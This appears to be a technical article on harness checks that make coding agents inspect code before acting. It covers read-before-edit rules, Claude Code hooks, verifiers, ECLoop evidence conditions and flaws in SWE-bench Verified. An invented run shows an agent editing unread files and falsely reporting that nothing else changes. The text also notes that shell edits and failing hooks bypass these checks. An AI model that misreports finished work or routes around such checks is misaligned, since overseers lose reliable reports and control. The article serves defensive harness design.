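# Making AI agents inspect before they act: harness rules, prompts and verifiers

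## How an agent works and where a check can be placed

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository in a loop. It proposes an action, such as opening a file or changing a line, receives the result, and proposes another. People use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and do routine maintenance.

Such agents often act too early. They change code they have not opened, or report a task as finished without running anything to confirm it. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature commitment. Its typical case is an edit that looks right until you read a caller, meaning another piece of code that uses the edited function. Developers have responded with checks that block an action until the agent has looked at what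 the action depends on. Where such a check can go depends on how the agent's loop runs.

### The loop

The model only turns text into text, so the software around it, the harness, opens files and starts programs. The harness gives the model a list of tools to choose from. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness with a fairly typical list: read a file, write a file, replace a passage in a file, list or search files, fetch a web page, run a shell command. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and its arguments.

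On each turn, that harness assembles the model's input from its instructions, the task and the history so far. The model replies with some reasoning and one or more tool calls. The harness runs the calls and appends the results to the history. The run ends when the model sends a closing message instead of a call, or when the run reaches a limit (300 steps in Fan and colleagues' experiments). The full record of calls and results is called the trajectory.

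The model's only information about the repository comes from its training and the text the harness sends, and the harness resends the history with every call. Token use therefore grows with the square of the run's length, as Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on the benchmark. (A token is a word or part of one.) If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 110,000 over ten turns and 420,000 over twenty.

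Each call also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can use for input and output together. An agent can fill it, since OpenAI's description of the loop inside Codex warns that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. Fan and colleagues tested harnesses that don't shorten the history, using 500 bug-fixing tasks and averaging over four models. With a window of 32,000 tokens, 78.7% of runs exceeded the window and ended there, compared with 8.7% at 128,000 tokens. Most harnesses therefore shorten the history as it grows, by cutting old tool results to stubs or summarising them. A file that the agent opened on turn 5 may be gone from the model's input by turn 60, though the trajectory still records that the agent read it.

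### A run that goes wrong

Take an invented repository with two files that matter.

```python
# dates.py
from datetime import datetime

def parse_date(text):
    return datetime.strptime(text.strip(), "%Y-%m-%d").date()

# report.py
from dates import parse_date

def due_label(row):
    try:
        return parse_date(row["due"]).strftime("%d %b")
    except ValueError:
        return "no date"
```

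A user asks an agent to fix `parse_date`, which crashes on a blank date and should return `None` instead. The user does not mention that `report.py` relies on the crash, catching the error and printing "no date".

Some of the agent's actions only gather information, such as reading a file, searching or running a diagnostic command. Others are commitment actions, which change or finalise something, such as an edit, a database write or a submission. An unverified action is a commitment action that the agent takes before it has observed the facts the action depends on. The run below contains two unverified actions.

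| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | `dates.py`, `report.py`, `test_dates.py` | Information-gathering |
| 2 | Overwrites `dates.py` with a `parse_date` written from memory | File saved | Commitment, unverified |
| 3 | Calls `parse_date("")` from the shell | `None` | Information-gathering |
| 4 | Finishes, with the message that it has fixed the bug and nothing else changes | The run ends | Commitment, unverified |

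At step 2 the agent had never opened `dates.py`. It wrote the function from memory and left out the `.strip()`, so dates with a trailing space, which used to parse, now raise an error. The new function also returns `None` for a blank date. `report.py`, which the agent had not opened either, calls `strftime` on that result and does not catch the `AttributeError` this raises, so a report that used to print "no date" now crashes on the first blank record. Step 3 exercises only the behaviour the agent had just written. At step 4 the agent makes a claim about the rest of the program, though the trajectory contains no observation of it.

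The definition concerns what the agent had observed, not whether the action turned out well. Step 2 would still have been unverified if the remembered file had matched the real one and nothing else had called `parse_date`. Applying the definition also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide which facts an action depends on. An edit to `dates.py` obviously depends on the contents of `dates.py`, but only someone who has searched for callers would know that it also depends on `report.py`. Xu and colleagues add that an agent may also have missed related implementations, tests and behavioural constraints.

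### Where a harness can step in

Every call passes through the harness before it takes effect, so the harness can block it. A gate is a check that holds or refuses a commitment action until a stated condition is met. The same run shows what gates at different points would have caught.

The harness can require a written plan or a reproduction script (a short program that triggers the bug) before the agent attempts a fix. A script that called `parse_date("")` would have confirmed the crash, and Python's error report would have shown the failing line, including its `.strip()` call. But the error report would not have pointed to `report.py`.

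Before each edit, the harness can check what the agent has read. Fan and colleagues' harness refuses to edit or overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session. A rule like that would have blocked step 2, and the agent would have opened `dates.py` and probably kept the `.strip()`. But the rule would not have made it open `report.py`, which it never tried to edit. To catch that mistake, the harness would need a condition about callers, like those Xu and colleagues' system writes for each task.

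The harness can require a test run before the agent finishes. This helps here only if some test runs the report with a blank date. If `test_dates.py` is the only test file in the repository and covers only well-formed dates, the suite passes even if the report fails on a blank one.

A verifier, which is a separate model call or program, can judge the patch after the agent finishes and before anyone accepts it. A verifier that searches the repository for `parse_date` finds `report.py` at once, but one that receives only the changed lines is as likely to miss that file as the agent was.

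A harness can also run a check straight after an edit. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a fast code checker over each Python file the agent changes and adds the findings to the tool result, so the agent sees syntax errors and undefined names while they are easy to fix. The checker would miss both mistakes in `parse_date` because the new code is valid Python.

### What a hook is

The maker of a harness can build a gate into it. Users who can't or don't want to change the harness can often add a gate from outside with a hook, which is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point. Anthropic's hooks reference for Claude Code describes the sequence, which is as follows for an edit to `dates.py`.

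1. The model requests the edit.
2. The harness compares the name of the tool with the patterns in its settings and finds that a hook applies to edits.
3. The harness starts the hook program and passes it the proposed call as structured text, including the tool's name and the full path of the file.
4. The program inspects the call and ends with an exit code, the number that every program returns when it stops. Code 0 raises no objection, and the call goes on to the harness's ordinary permission checks. Code 2 blocks it.
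5. If the program blocked the call, the harness does not run it, and sends the model the program's error message where the result would have been. The model reads the message and chooses its next action.

Such a program can be short. A sample script in Anthropic's hooks guide pulls the file path out of the proposed call and compares it with three protected patterns. If one matches, the script prints a line naming the match and exits with code 2. That line may be the only information the model gets about the refusal, so "Read dates.py before editing it", which gives the model a next step, is more useful than "Blocked".

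In Claude Code, the PreToolUse event occurs before a tool call. PostToolUse occurs after a call has succeeded, which is too late to prevent it, though a hook there can still pass a warning to the model. The Stop event occurs when the agent has finished responding, and a hook there can send the agent back to work and give a reason. If this happens eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn to avoid an endless loop. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. Codex also has hooks, and Xu and colleagues used them to attach their gate without changing the model or its tools.

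By default, if a hook crashes, times out or its path is mistyped, Claude Code normally carries out the action anyway. Exit code 1, the conventional Unix sign of failure, does not block the action either. The `onFailure` setting can reverse this default for tool calls, but it has no effect on Stop hooks. A hook that watches only the editing tools does not run when the agent rewrites the same file with a shell command.

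### Unverified actions and the resolve rate

Trials of these checks rarely count unverified actions. Most report the resolve rate, the share of benchmark tasks whose final patch passes a set of hidden tests. Xu and colleagues, for example, built their gate to prevent premature edits and submissions, but their main measure is the share of tasks the agent resolves in a single run. They don't report how many premature actions occurred with or without the gate.

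The resolve rate can rise without unverified actions becoming less common. If the hidden tests try an empty string and an ordinary date, and none of them covers the report, the `parse_date` patch passes despite two unverified actions. An agent can also open every relevant file, misread one and still fail the task, a possibility that Xu and colleagues concede for their own system. The two measures also count different things. The resolve rate counts tasks, each of which passes or fails once, while a single run may contain ten edits, and a gate could cut the unverified ones from eight to one without making the patch pass.

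Fan and colleagues found a similar effect when they switched on a planning tool for their two stronger models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for one model and from 68 to 53 for the other, mostly because the agent made fewer checks after editing. Resolve rates fell by only 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points. Fan and colleagues call the lost checks redundant, which is fair by that measure, but hidden tests cannot show whether a lost check would have found damage that the tests don't cover.

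### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Most of the trials use SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, pairs resolved GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that resolved them. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. Grading uses tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, along with regression tests that passed before and should still pass. The agent sees neither set, and it fails the task if any test fails.

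Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests accepted only one of several valid solutions. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, three per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The review missed many defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one pylint task is to improve the handling of type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue. A correct fix that gives the function a different name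 fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description. The description of one sympy task covers a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole set because the auditors chose problems that a strong model kept failing. Still, at least about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are defective, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had earlier estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

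The audit also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training, which bears directly on agents that edit from memory. OpenAI used one model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for task details, and each could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem statement for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix, down to the class and method name, from a fragment of the issue's description. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of the same problem.

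A trial that runs the same model on the same tasks with and without a gate is partly protected from these problems, since the bad tests apply to both arms. But bad tests leave less room for improvement. The stronger model in Xu and colleagues' main experiment resolved 75.8% of the tasks without a gate, which left 121 unresolved, and some of those probably could not be resolved by any amount of inspection. Contamination is harder to allow for. In the `parse_date` run, the model remembered the file wrongly, so forcing it to read the file would have helped. In a well-known public repository, the model's memory may be exact, and an unverified edit would then pass as easily as a careful one. A gate might therefore look less useful on SWE-bench Verified than it would on a company's private code, though neither OpenAI's audit nor Epoch AI's page tests that.

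## Refusing edits to files the agent has not read

The read-before-edit rule blocks edits to any existing file the agent has not read in the current session. It addresses two faults. The model may write from memory, as the agent did when it overwrote `dates.py`, or it may work from old text because somebody has changed the file since the model read it. Claude Code and Fan and colleagues' harness both have a version of the rule, but the versions differ in most of the details.

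### The rule as an algorithm

The harness keeps a table for each session, with one entry for every file the agent has read. Each entry records the file's path, a fingerprint of its contents, and whether the agent read the whole file. When the agent asks to edit a file, the edit tool looks up the file's entry before changing anything. The sketch below, in simplified Python, follows Fan and colleagues' descriptions of their tools and adds one check from Claude Code.

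```python
seen = {}                    # one table per session: path -> (hash, complete)

def read_file(path, offset=1, limit=2000):
    path = resolve(path)
    text = load(path)
    complete = offset == 1 and limit >= line_count(text)
    if seen.get(path) == (digest(text), True):
        complete = True      # a short reread does not cancel a full read
    seen[path] = (digest(text), complete)
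    return numbered_lines(text, offset, limit)

def edit_file(path, old, new):
    path = resolve(path)
    if path not in seen or not seen[path][1]:
        return error(f"Read all of {path} before editing it.")
    text = load(path)
    if digest(text) != seen[path][0]:
        return error(f"{path} has changed since you read it. Read it again.")
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        return error(f"The old text must occur exactly once in {path}.")
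    if not user_approves(path, old, new):
        return error("The user declined this edit.")
    if load(path) != text:   # the user may have taken minutes to answer
        return error(f"{path} has just changed. Read it again.")
    updated = text.replace(old, new)
    save(path, updated)
    seen[path] = (digest(updated), True)
    return diff(text, updated)
```

`digest` computes a content hash, a short string that in practice changes whenever the contents change. `resolve` converts every spelling of a path to a single form, so `./dates.py` and `dates.py` share an entry. A tool that overwrites whole files needs the same lookup, but it can skip the lookup for new files because there is nothing to read.

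After a successful edit, the sketch stores the hash of the new text and treats the file as read, so the agent doesn't have to reread it after each of its own edits. Fan and colleagues' harness does the same.

A harness can also compare timestamps, which takes less computation but is less reliable. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside account of the tool before Anthropic loosened its rule, notes that cloud sync services and antivirus software often update a file's timestamp without changing its contents. Claude Code therefore also compared the contents when the timestamp was newer, provided the agent had read the whole file. An edit tool has to load the file anyway, so comparing hashes from the start adds almost no computation.

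The late check in the sketch comes from the same account. Claude Code checked the file for changes before it showed the user a permission dialog, so that nobody would review an edit that was bound to fail. Because the user might then leave the dialog open for minutes, the harness checked again immediately before writing, and did nothing else between the check and the write.

Suppose the agent is fixing `parse_date` while the user has the same file open in an editor.

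| Event | Entry for `dates.py` afterwards | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to overwrite the file | None | Refusal: read the file first |
| The agent reads the file | Hash A, complete | The full text |
| The user saves a change | Hash A, although the file now has hash B | Nothing |
| The agent tries to replace a line | Hash A, complete | Refusal: the file has changed |
| The agent reads the file again | Hash B, complete | The new text |
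| The agent replaces the line | Hash C, complete | The lines that changed |

After a refusal, the model may send the same edit again. Fan and colleagues tell the model in the system prompt to fix the input after an error and not to repeat the call. If the model sends the same failing call five times in a row, their harness adds a reminder to try something else, and after eight it ends the run. A harness could also return the file's text with the refusal and count that as the read, which would save a turn on small files.

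### What counts as a read

Fan and colleagues count a read only if it starts at line 1 and covers the whole file. After a partial read, a model can't tell whether the passage it wants to replace also occurs elsewhere in the file, and it may not know about nearby code that affects the change.

The strict version has trouble with long files. The read tool returns 2,000 lines by default, so the agent must request the rest of a longer file before it can edit it. Above a size limit, the tool returns an error and suggests using the shell. The agent then can't complete the full read that the edit tool requires, and must edit the file through the shell, where the rule doesn't apply. The harness also cuts every tool result to 24,000 characters. According to the tool's description, a read is full when the requested range covers the file, with no exception for output that has been cut. A 40,000-character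 file might therefore pass as fully read when the model has received only 60% of it. Anyone who builds this rule should set the `complete` flag based on what the model actually received.

Fan and colleagues' search tool returns matching lines but doesn't update the table, so the agent still has to read the file before editing it. Claude Code used to work this way too. According to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates*, version 2.1.160 changed this on June 1, 2026, to remove redundant reads. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* release notes confirm that viewing a single file with `grep`, `egrep` or `fgrep` now satisfies the rule.

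Anthropic's current reference lists other shell commands that count, including `cat`, `head`, `tail` and `sed -n` with a line range. Each must name a single file, without pipes or redirects. The list has an odd consequence. If the Read tool cuts a file short and marks the result as partial, the read doesn't count, but `head dates.py` does count, even though it prints ten lines by default. So does `grep -n "def parse_date" dates.py`, which prints a single line:

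```
3:def parse_date(text):
```

An agent that has seen only this line passes the check without seeing the `.strip()` call on the next one. As a compromise, the harness could record which lines the model has received and require the edited passage to fall within them. That would allow a targeted search followed by a targeted edit, but would stop an agent from rewriting a function after seeing only its name.

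Since version 2.1.208, Claude Code has required only Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models to read a file before editing it. Newer models may edit a file they have not read, as long as the Read tool is available and reading the file would not need the user's permission. If a file has changed since the model read it, the edit can still go through if the old text exactly matches the current contents in only one place. The result then includes a notice that the file contains other changes. Anthropic argues that matching against the current contents keeps the edit safe. The reference gives no figures to support the choice of models.

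A team that wants the strict rule for a newer model can rebuild it with two hooks. One runs after each successful read and saves the file's path and hash in a record for that session. The other runs before each edit, looks up the path, and exits with code 2 to block the edit if the entry is missing or out of date. The hooks should also cover the tool that overwrites whole files.

### When the text has left the model's context

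The table records that the harness once returned a file's text to the model, but not whether that text is still in the model's input. In Fan and colleagues' harness, an entry stays in the table for the whole session. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces the text from an old file read with a note that gives the text's length and suggests reading the file again. If the history keeps growing, the same model summarises the oldest part under headings that include "Files touched". The model may then have only a line recording that it examined `dates.py`, but the gate will still let it edit the file.

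*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) removed required facts from the context in controlled tasks and found that models failed at the work that depended on each missing fact. Models used a fact at the far end of a 128,000-character context as reliably as one beside the edit, so an old read is fine as long as the harness has kept its text in the context.

One fix is to tie each table entry to the message that contains the text, and to delete the entry when the harness shortens or summarises that message. The agent then has to reread the file before its next edit. Letting the model decide whether to retrieve the text is less reliable. Fan and colleagues gave their models a tool for retrieving removed results, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, no model called it. The models could have reopened the files instead, so this doesn't prove that they edited without the text.

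A summary can also be wrong about what the agent observed. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a Claude Code session in which a timeout killed a long-running script before it had written its results to disk. Claude Code then compacted the history, replacing it with a summary that recorded the partial results as if those steps had finished. A later session, running a different model version, treated them as confirmed. The paper reports one author's experience with test results, not file contents, but a summary could misdescribe a function in the same way, and rereading the file would correct the error.

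Claude Code's Read tool used to return a short notice that a file was unchanged, instead of its text, when the agent reread a file that had not changed. This saved tokens when the earlier copy was still in the context, but it could leave the model without the text if the harness had removed that copy. Anthropic (2026) lists the removal of the notice in its changelog for November 3, and rereading an unchanged file now returns its contents.

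Resuming a session raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the harness logs each message, tool use and result so that a user can resume later. A new session starts with an empty context, so its table should start empty too. For a resumed session, the harness can rebuild the table if it stored a hash with each read, and the usual comparison will catch any file that has changed since. If it didn't store hashes, it can start with an empty table, and the agent will have to reread each file once before editing it.

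Each conversation should also have its own table instead of sharing one across the program. Claude Code can start a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, and the parent receives only the subagent's final report. If the subagent reads `dates.py`, the parent has not received the text, so that read should not allow the parent to edit the file.

### Edits through the shell

The rule is part of the edit tool, so it does not stop the agent from changing a file with a shell command such as `sed -i` or a short Python script. In Fan and colleagues' harness, shell commands don't update the table. If the agent changes a file through the shell and then uses the edit tool, the tool refuses until the agent has read the file, but by then the unverified edit has already happened.

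Agents often use the shell even when they have other tools. In Fan and colleagues' runs, the model Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B issued 40.4% of its workspace actions through the shell on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. These figures don't separate edits from other actions, many of which were probably tests and searches.

A harness can handle file edits made through the shell in several ways, each with a drawback. It can search commands for signs of writing, such as `sed -i` or a redirect to a file, but this can miss a script that edits files. It can compare the hashes of all the project's files before and after each command, which detects every change, but only after it has happened. It can also run the shell with read-only access to the source files, which prevents the edits but breaks formatters, code generators and many build steps. Comparing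 hashes suits most projects best. When a command changes a file the agent has not read, the harness can add a warning to the result and tell the agent to inspect the change.

### How the edit format affects the rule

How much the rule adds depends on what the agent must supply to make an edit. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documentation describes the usual format, in which the model sends the old text and the new text, and the harness replaces the old with the new. Claude Code and the harness from Fan and colleagues both require the old text to match the file exactly. It must also occur only once, unless the model asks to replace every occurrence.

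Exact matching is a weak test of whether the model knows the file. If the agent misremembers the body of `parse_date` and sends a version without `.strip()` as the old text, the edit fails because `dates.py` contains no such text, and the agent has a reason to open the file. But the test covers only the text the model sends. An agent could guess the line `def parse_date(text):`, replace it with the same line plus a check for blank input, and succeed without reading the file. A model that has memorized a public repository could match longer passages too.

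The format also has drawbacks. A single wrong space causes a mismatch, a passage that occurs twice is ambiguous, and deleting a long function requires repeating all of it. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes models copying the line numbers from the Read tool's output into the old text, or producing curly quotation marks where the file has straight ones. According to that account, Claude Code corrected for both.

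*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu et al., 2026) replaces text matching with edits to named parts of a program. Its read tool returns a complete function or class when the agent gives its name. Its edit tool takes a name such as `User.load`, an operation (insert, replace or remove) and any new code, and rejects the change if the result has a syntax error. In the paper's example, removing a function takes about 2 lines instead of about 44. On SWE-bench Verified, this interface raised the resolve rate by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points for most of the six models tested and used 12–38% fewer tokens in most cases. GPT-5-nano, a small model, gained 20.8 points, as the share of its runs that produced no patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%.

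This format makes the read-before-edit rule more useful. The model no longer has to reproduce any old code, so it can replace `parse_date` by guessing only the function's name. Kim and colleagues' published edit algorithm checks that the name exists and that the new code parses, but not whether the agent has read the function, so the `parse_date` written from memory would pass.

| Edit format | What the agent must supply | Result if the agent has not read the file |
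|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the whole file | The new file | Always succeeds, and may delete code the agent never saw |
| Replace exact text | The old passage and the new one | Fails if the remembered passage is wrong |
| Replace a named function | The name and the new code | Succeeds if the name exists |
| Replace lines by number | A range of lines and the new code | Succeeds, possibly in the wrong place |

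Relaxing the rule is therefore easiest to defend for exact replacement, which already catches some errors by failing when the text to be replaced doesn't match the file. Overwrites and edits to named functions don't otherwise require the model to show that it has the current code. Replacement by line number also depends heavily on checking whether the file has changed since the model read it, because adding one line near the top changes the number of every line below.

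### When a user changes the code during the run

The changed-file check matters when people and agents work on the same files. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed an existing collection of real coding sessions and found changes by the user in 59.0% of them. They then built SWE-Touch, a test in which a simulated user changes the code while the agent is working.

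For each task, a separate agent wrote a small edit, averaging seven changed lines, that looked reasonable but conflicted with the task. Tan and colleagues confirmed that the edit did not solve the task and that the official fix no longer worked with the edit in place. When the agent being tested read or changed the relevant code, the harness inserted the edit and sent a message from the simulated user, up to three times per run. Nine models each attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times, with and without the user's edits.

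The edits lowered the resolve rate by 7.7 points on average, but the drop varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7, which had ranked third, fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. The conflicting code remained at the end of 63.3% of the failed runs.

Agents in this test worked only through the shell, so no read-before-edit rule applied. A strict rule in an edit tool would have made an agent reread the file before changing it if the user had edited it in the meantime. That would help an agent that had missed the user's change. Tan and colleagues also saw agents notice the user's code and then leave it alone or replace it without checking the result, and rereading would not prevent either. The rule also has no effect if the agent never edits that file again.

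Making more calls did not reliably improve results. Seven of the nine models made more calls when the user intervened, but DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.7 more per task and still lost 11.0 points, while GPT 5.5 made fewer and lost 1.3. The test is deliberately harsh, because every user edit is wrong for the task. Users mostly make changes they want to keep, and these resolve rates don't measure the damage an agent does when it overwrites such a change from an outdated copy of the file.

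Suppose the user edits one function in `dates.py` while the agent is working on another. The strict rule refuses the agent's next edit until the agent rereads the file. Claude Code's looser rule applies the edit, because the old text still matches, and adds a note that the file has other changes. This preserves the user's work, but the agent has edited the file before learning what the user changed. If the two functions depend on each other, the agent finds out only if it rereads the file in response to the note.

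### What the rule guarantees

In its strict form, the rule guarantees that when the agent edits a file, the harness has already returned the file's full text to the model during this session, and the file has not changed since, apart from the agent's own edits. If table entries expire when the harness shortens the history, the rule also guarantees that the text is still in the model's input.

The rule prevents one kind of unverified action, an edit to a file whose contents the agent has not seen. Passing the check doesn't show that the model understood or used the text. After a refusal, an agent can read the file and resend exactly the same edit, and the rule will allow it. The rule also doesn't make the agent read the callers of the function it is editing. Requiring that takes a condition written for the particular task.

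*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* offers a way to count what remains. For each edit, it defines coherence debt as the number of required facts that the model has neither in its context nor in its memory from training:

*D* = |*C* \ (*R* ∪ *K*)|

Here *C* is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* the facts in the model's context, and *K* the facts the model already knows. The `parse_date` fix requires three facts: the date format, the `.strip()` call, and the fact that `report.py` relies on getting an error for a blank date. If the model correctly guesses only the format, its debt is two. Reading `dates.py` supplies the `.strip()` call and reduces the debt to one. The debt stays at one because the rule does not make the agent read `report.py`.

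The study's experiments show how much depends on *K*. In one, models had to convert code from the old version to the new version of each of four invented software libraries. In 154 trials without the files or the conversion rules, no model met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included them, 299 of 300 trials met at least 9. In another test, seven models updated code for a copy of Pydantic, a popular Python library, that had been renamed so that their knowledge of the real one no longer helped. In 66 of 70 trials, they passed the same 24 of 79 tests. When a model lacked a fact, it usually invented a file or guessed a value instead of leaving a gap.

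These results support making agents look at unfamiliar code. However, in 397 SWE-bench Verified runs, covering 100 tasks from eight repositories and four combinations of model and harness, what the agents read did not predict whether they succeeded. The paper's explanation is that the models probably already knew these public repositories, so they could rely on memory for code they had not read.

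The finding is evidence against treating a read as proof of a good edit, but it does not test the read-before-edit rule. The study measured how many of an edited file's imported files the agent had read shortly before the edit, not whether it had read the edited file itself. It also counted a file that imports nothing from the project as fully covered. Such a measure could easily miss a harmful edit to an unread file.

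Still, the study gives a good reason not to judge a harness by its read logs alone. Of 124 simulated runs in which the agent had every fact it needed, 119 passed their tests, but a measure based only on reads reported missing facts because it could not count what the model already knew. Having the facts also didn't determine how the agent used them. In all 39 trials where a written coding standard contradicted working code, the agents followed the standard, even when it prescribed worse code. The study recommends checking what the agent produces, which tests and verifiers do.

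### The nearest evidence from a trial

No known trial runs the same agent with and without the read-before-edit rule and changes nothing else. The closest comparison is in Fan and colleagues' study, which tested four models with a full set of tools that included the rule, and with only a shell, which lacked it. The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3. Each attempted every task once under each condition, with a 128,000-token context window and a planning tool.

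| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The differences are statistically significant for every model except Nemotron-3 120B on SWE-bench Verified, but only for the smallest model on Terminal-Bench. The shell also lowered the mean cost per task on SWE-bench Verified for the two strongest models, from $2.33 to $1.11 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $3.14 to $1.72 for Mistral. On Terminal-Bench, the shell was again cheaper for Nemotron-3 550B, but Mistral's cost rose from $2.22 to $2.75.

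The gains for Nemotron-3 30B and Mistral cannot be credited to the rule, because removing the tools also removed the file table, the automatic code check after each Python edit, and the instructions for using the tools. Fan and colleagues warn that their comparison cannot separate the effects of these parts. The shell-only prompt still told the agent to read a file before changing it, but the harness no longer enforced this.

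The way the runs failed also suggests that the rule explains little of the gap. With only a shell, Nemotron-3 30B kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of its runs that ended without editing a file rose from 27.8% to 75.4%. Mistral's share rose 31.6 points, from 1.2% to 32.8%, which is more than its 23.2-point drop in resolve rate. A rule that refuses bad edits can't explain much of a gap that comes from runs with no edits. Kim and colleagues also found that replacing the read and edit tools together changed resolve rates by up to 20.8 points, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to the rule.

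The result for Nemotron-3 550B is more informative. This model did slightly better without the tools and the rule, so any protection the rule gave did not outweigh the tool set's other effects. The rule could have prevented some bad edits while the extra tool calls hurt the model's performance more elsewhere. The rule may also have had little effect, since *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* claims that models almost always read a file before editing it, although it gives no count. Fan and colleagues' measures don't include the number of refused edits, so their data cannot show which explanation is right.

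Their harness could run the missing trial with a small change. Two groups of runs would have the same tools, prompts and code checks, and the edit tool would still require exact old text. In one group the tool would enforce the rule. In the other it would do the same lookups but allow every edit, logging those the rule would have refused. The log would give the number of edits to unread or changed files, and comparing the groups would show whether refusing them changes the resolve rate. The harness would also need to log files changed through the shell, because an agent might respond to a refusal by making the same edit with `sed`. The trial should include private or renamed code, where a model can't rely on having seen the files in training.

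## Requiring evidence chosen for each task

Depending on the task, an agent may need to read more than the file it is editing, such as the callers of a shared function or the subclasses that override a method. Xu and colleagues built ECLoop to work out these requirements separately for each issue. ECLoop holds back the agent's edits and final submission until the trajectory shows that the agent has looked at what each one requires.

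*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses "premature commitment" in a different sense. It measures how early a model's internal state settles across repeated runs, which doesn't show whether the model had enough evidence.

### Drafting the conditions

Before the agent starts, ECLoop makes one extra model call. The model receives the issue and information about the repository's structure and returns a list of conditions. Each condition describes something the agent should observe and the kind of commitment action that must wait until it has done so. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the agent must inspect a function's callers before editing the function and check the available tests before submitting a patch.

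A condition can start out as a description, such as "the callers of the function to be edited". ECLoop then uses ordinary program analysis to find the matching code. It finds functions and classes in the syntax tree, callers in a call graph (a map of which functions call which), and overriding methods in the class hierarchy. It drops a condition if it can't find matching code or can't tell from the trajectory whether the agent has met the condition.

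Sometimes ECLoop can't do this step until the agent proposes an edit. The user in the running example names `parse_date`, so ECLoop can find its callers before the agent does anything. If the user had written only that blank due dates cause a crash, ECLoop might not be able to identify the function the agent was going to change. It would look up the callers when the agent proposed an edit, add the condition, and check it immediately. The agent would then first see the requirement in the message refusing its edit.

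Each finished condition has four parts:

φᵢ = ⟨bᵢ, vᵢ, Rᵢ, satᵢ⟩

Here bᵢ is the type of commitment action the condition guards, vᵢ is the function or class the condition concerns, Rᵢ is the pattern of events the trajectory must contain, and satᵢ is a test that returns 1 if the pattern has appeared and 0 otherwise. For the `parse_date` task, the list might contain four conditions, all with `parse_date` as vᵢ.

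| Condition | Action that must wait | What the trajectory must show |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Edit | The agent viewed `parse_date`, lines 3–4 of `dates.py` |
| φ₂ | Edit | The agent viewed `due_label`, lines 3–7 of `report.py`, which calls `parse_date` |
| φ₃ | Edit | A command called `parse_date` on blank text and failed with a `ValueError` |
| φ₄ | Submission | The agent ran `test_dates.py` |

### Two lists of missing evidence

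ECLoop turns each command and its output into events that record which files, lines and symbols the agent viewed, searched or changed, and how the command ended. It then checks these events against the conditions using fixed rules rather than a model, so an agent can't meet φ₂ just by writing that it has checked the callers.

From this comparison ECLoop computes the global evidence gap, which contains every condition the agent has not yet met:

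Uₜ = { φᵢ ∈ Cₜ : satᵢ(Zₜ) = 0 }

Cₜ is the set of conditions in force at step t, and Zₜ is the evidence recorded so far. ECLoop converts Uₜ, the conditions not yet met, into text and adds it to the model's input. Each condition disappears from the text once the agent meets it. The agent decides how to find the missing evidence and in what order.

When the agent proposes a commitment action aₜ, ECLoop computes a narrower set, the action-specific evidence gap:

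Uₜ(aₜ) = { φᵢ ∈ Cₜ : applies(φᵢ, aₜ) and satᵢ(Zₜ) = 0 }

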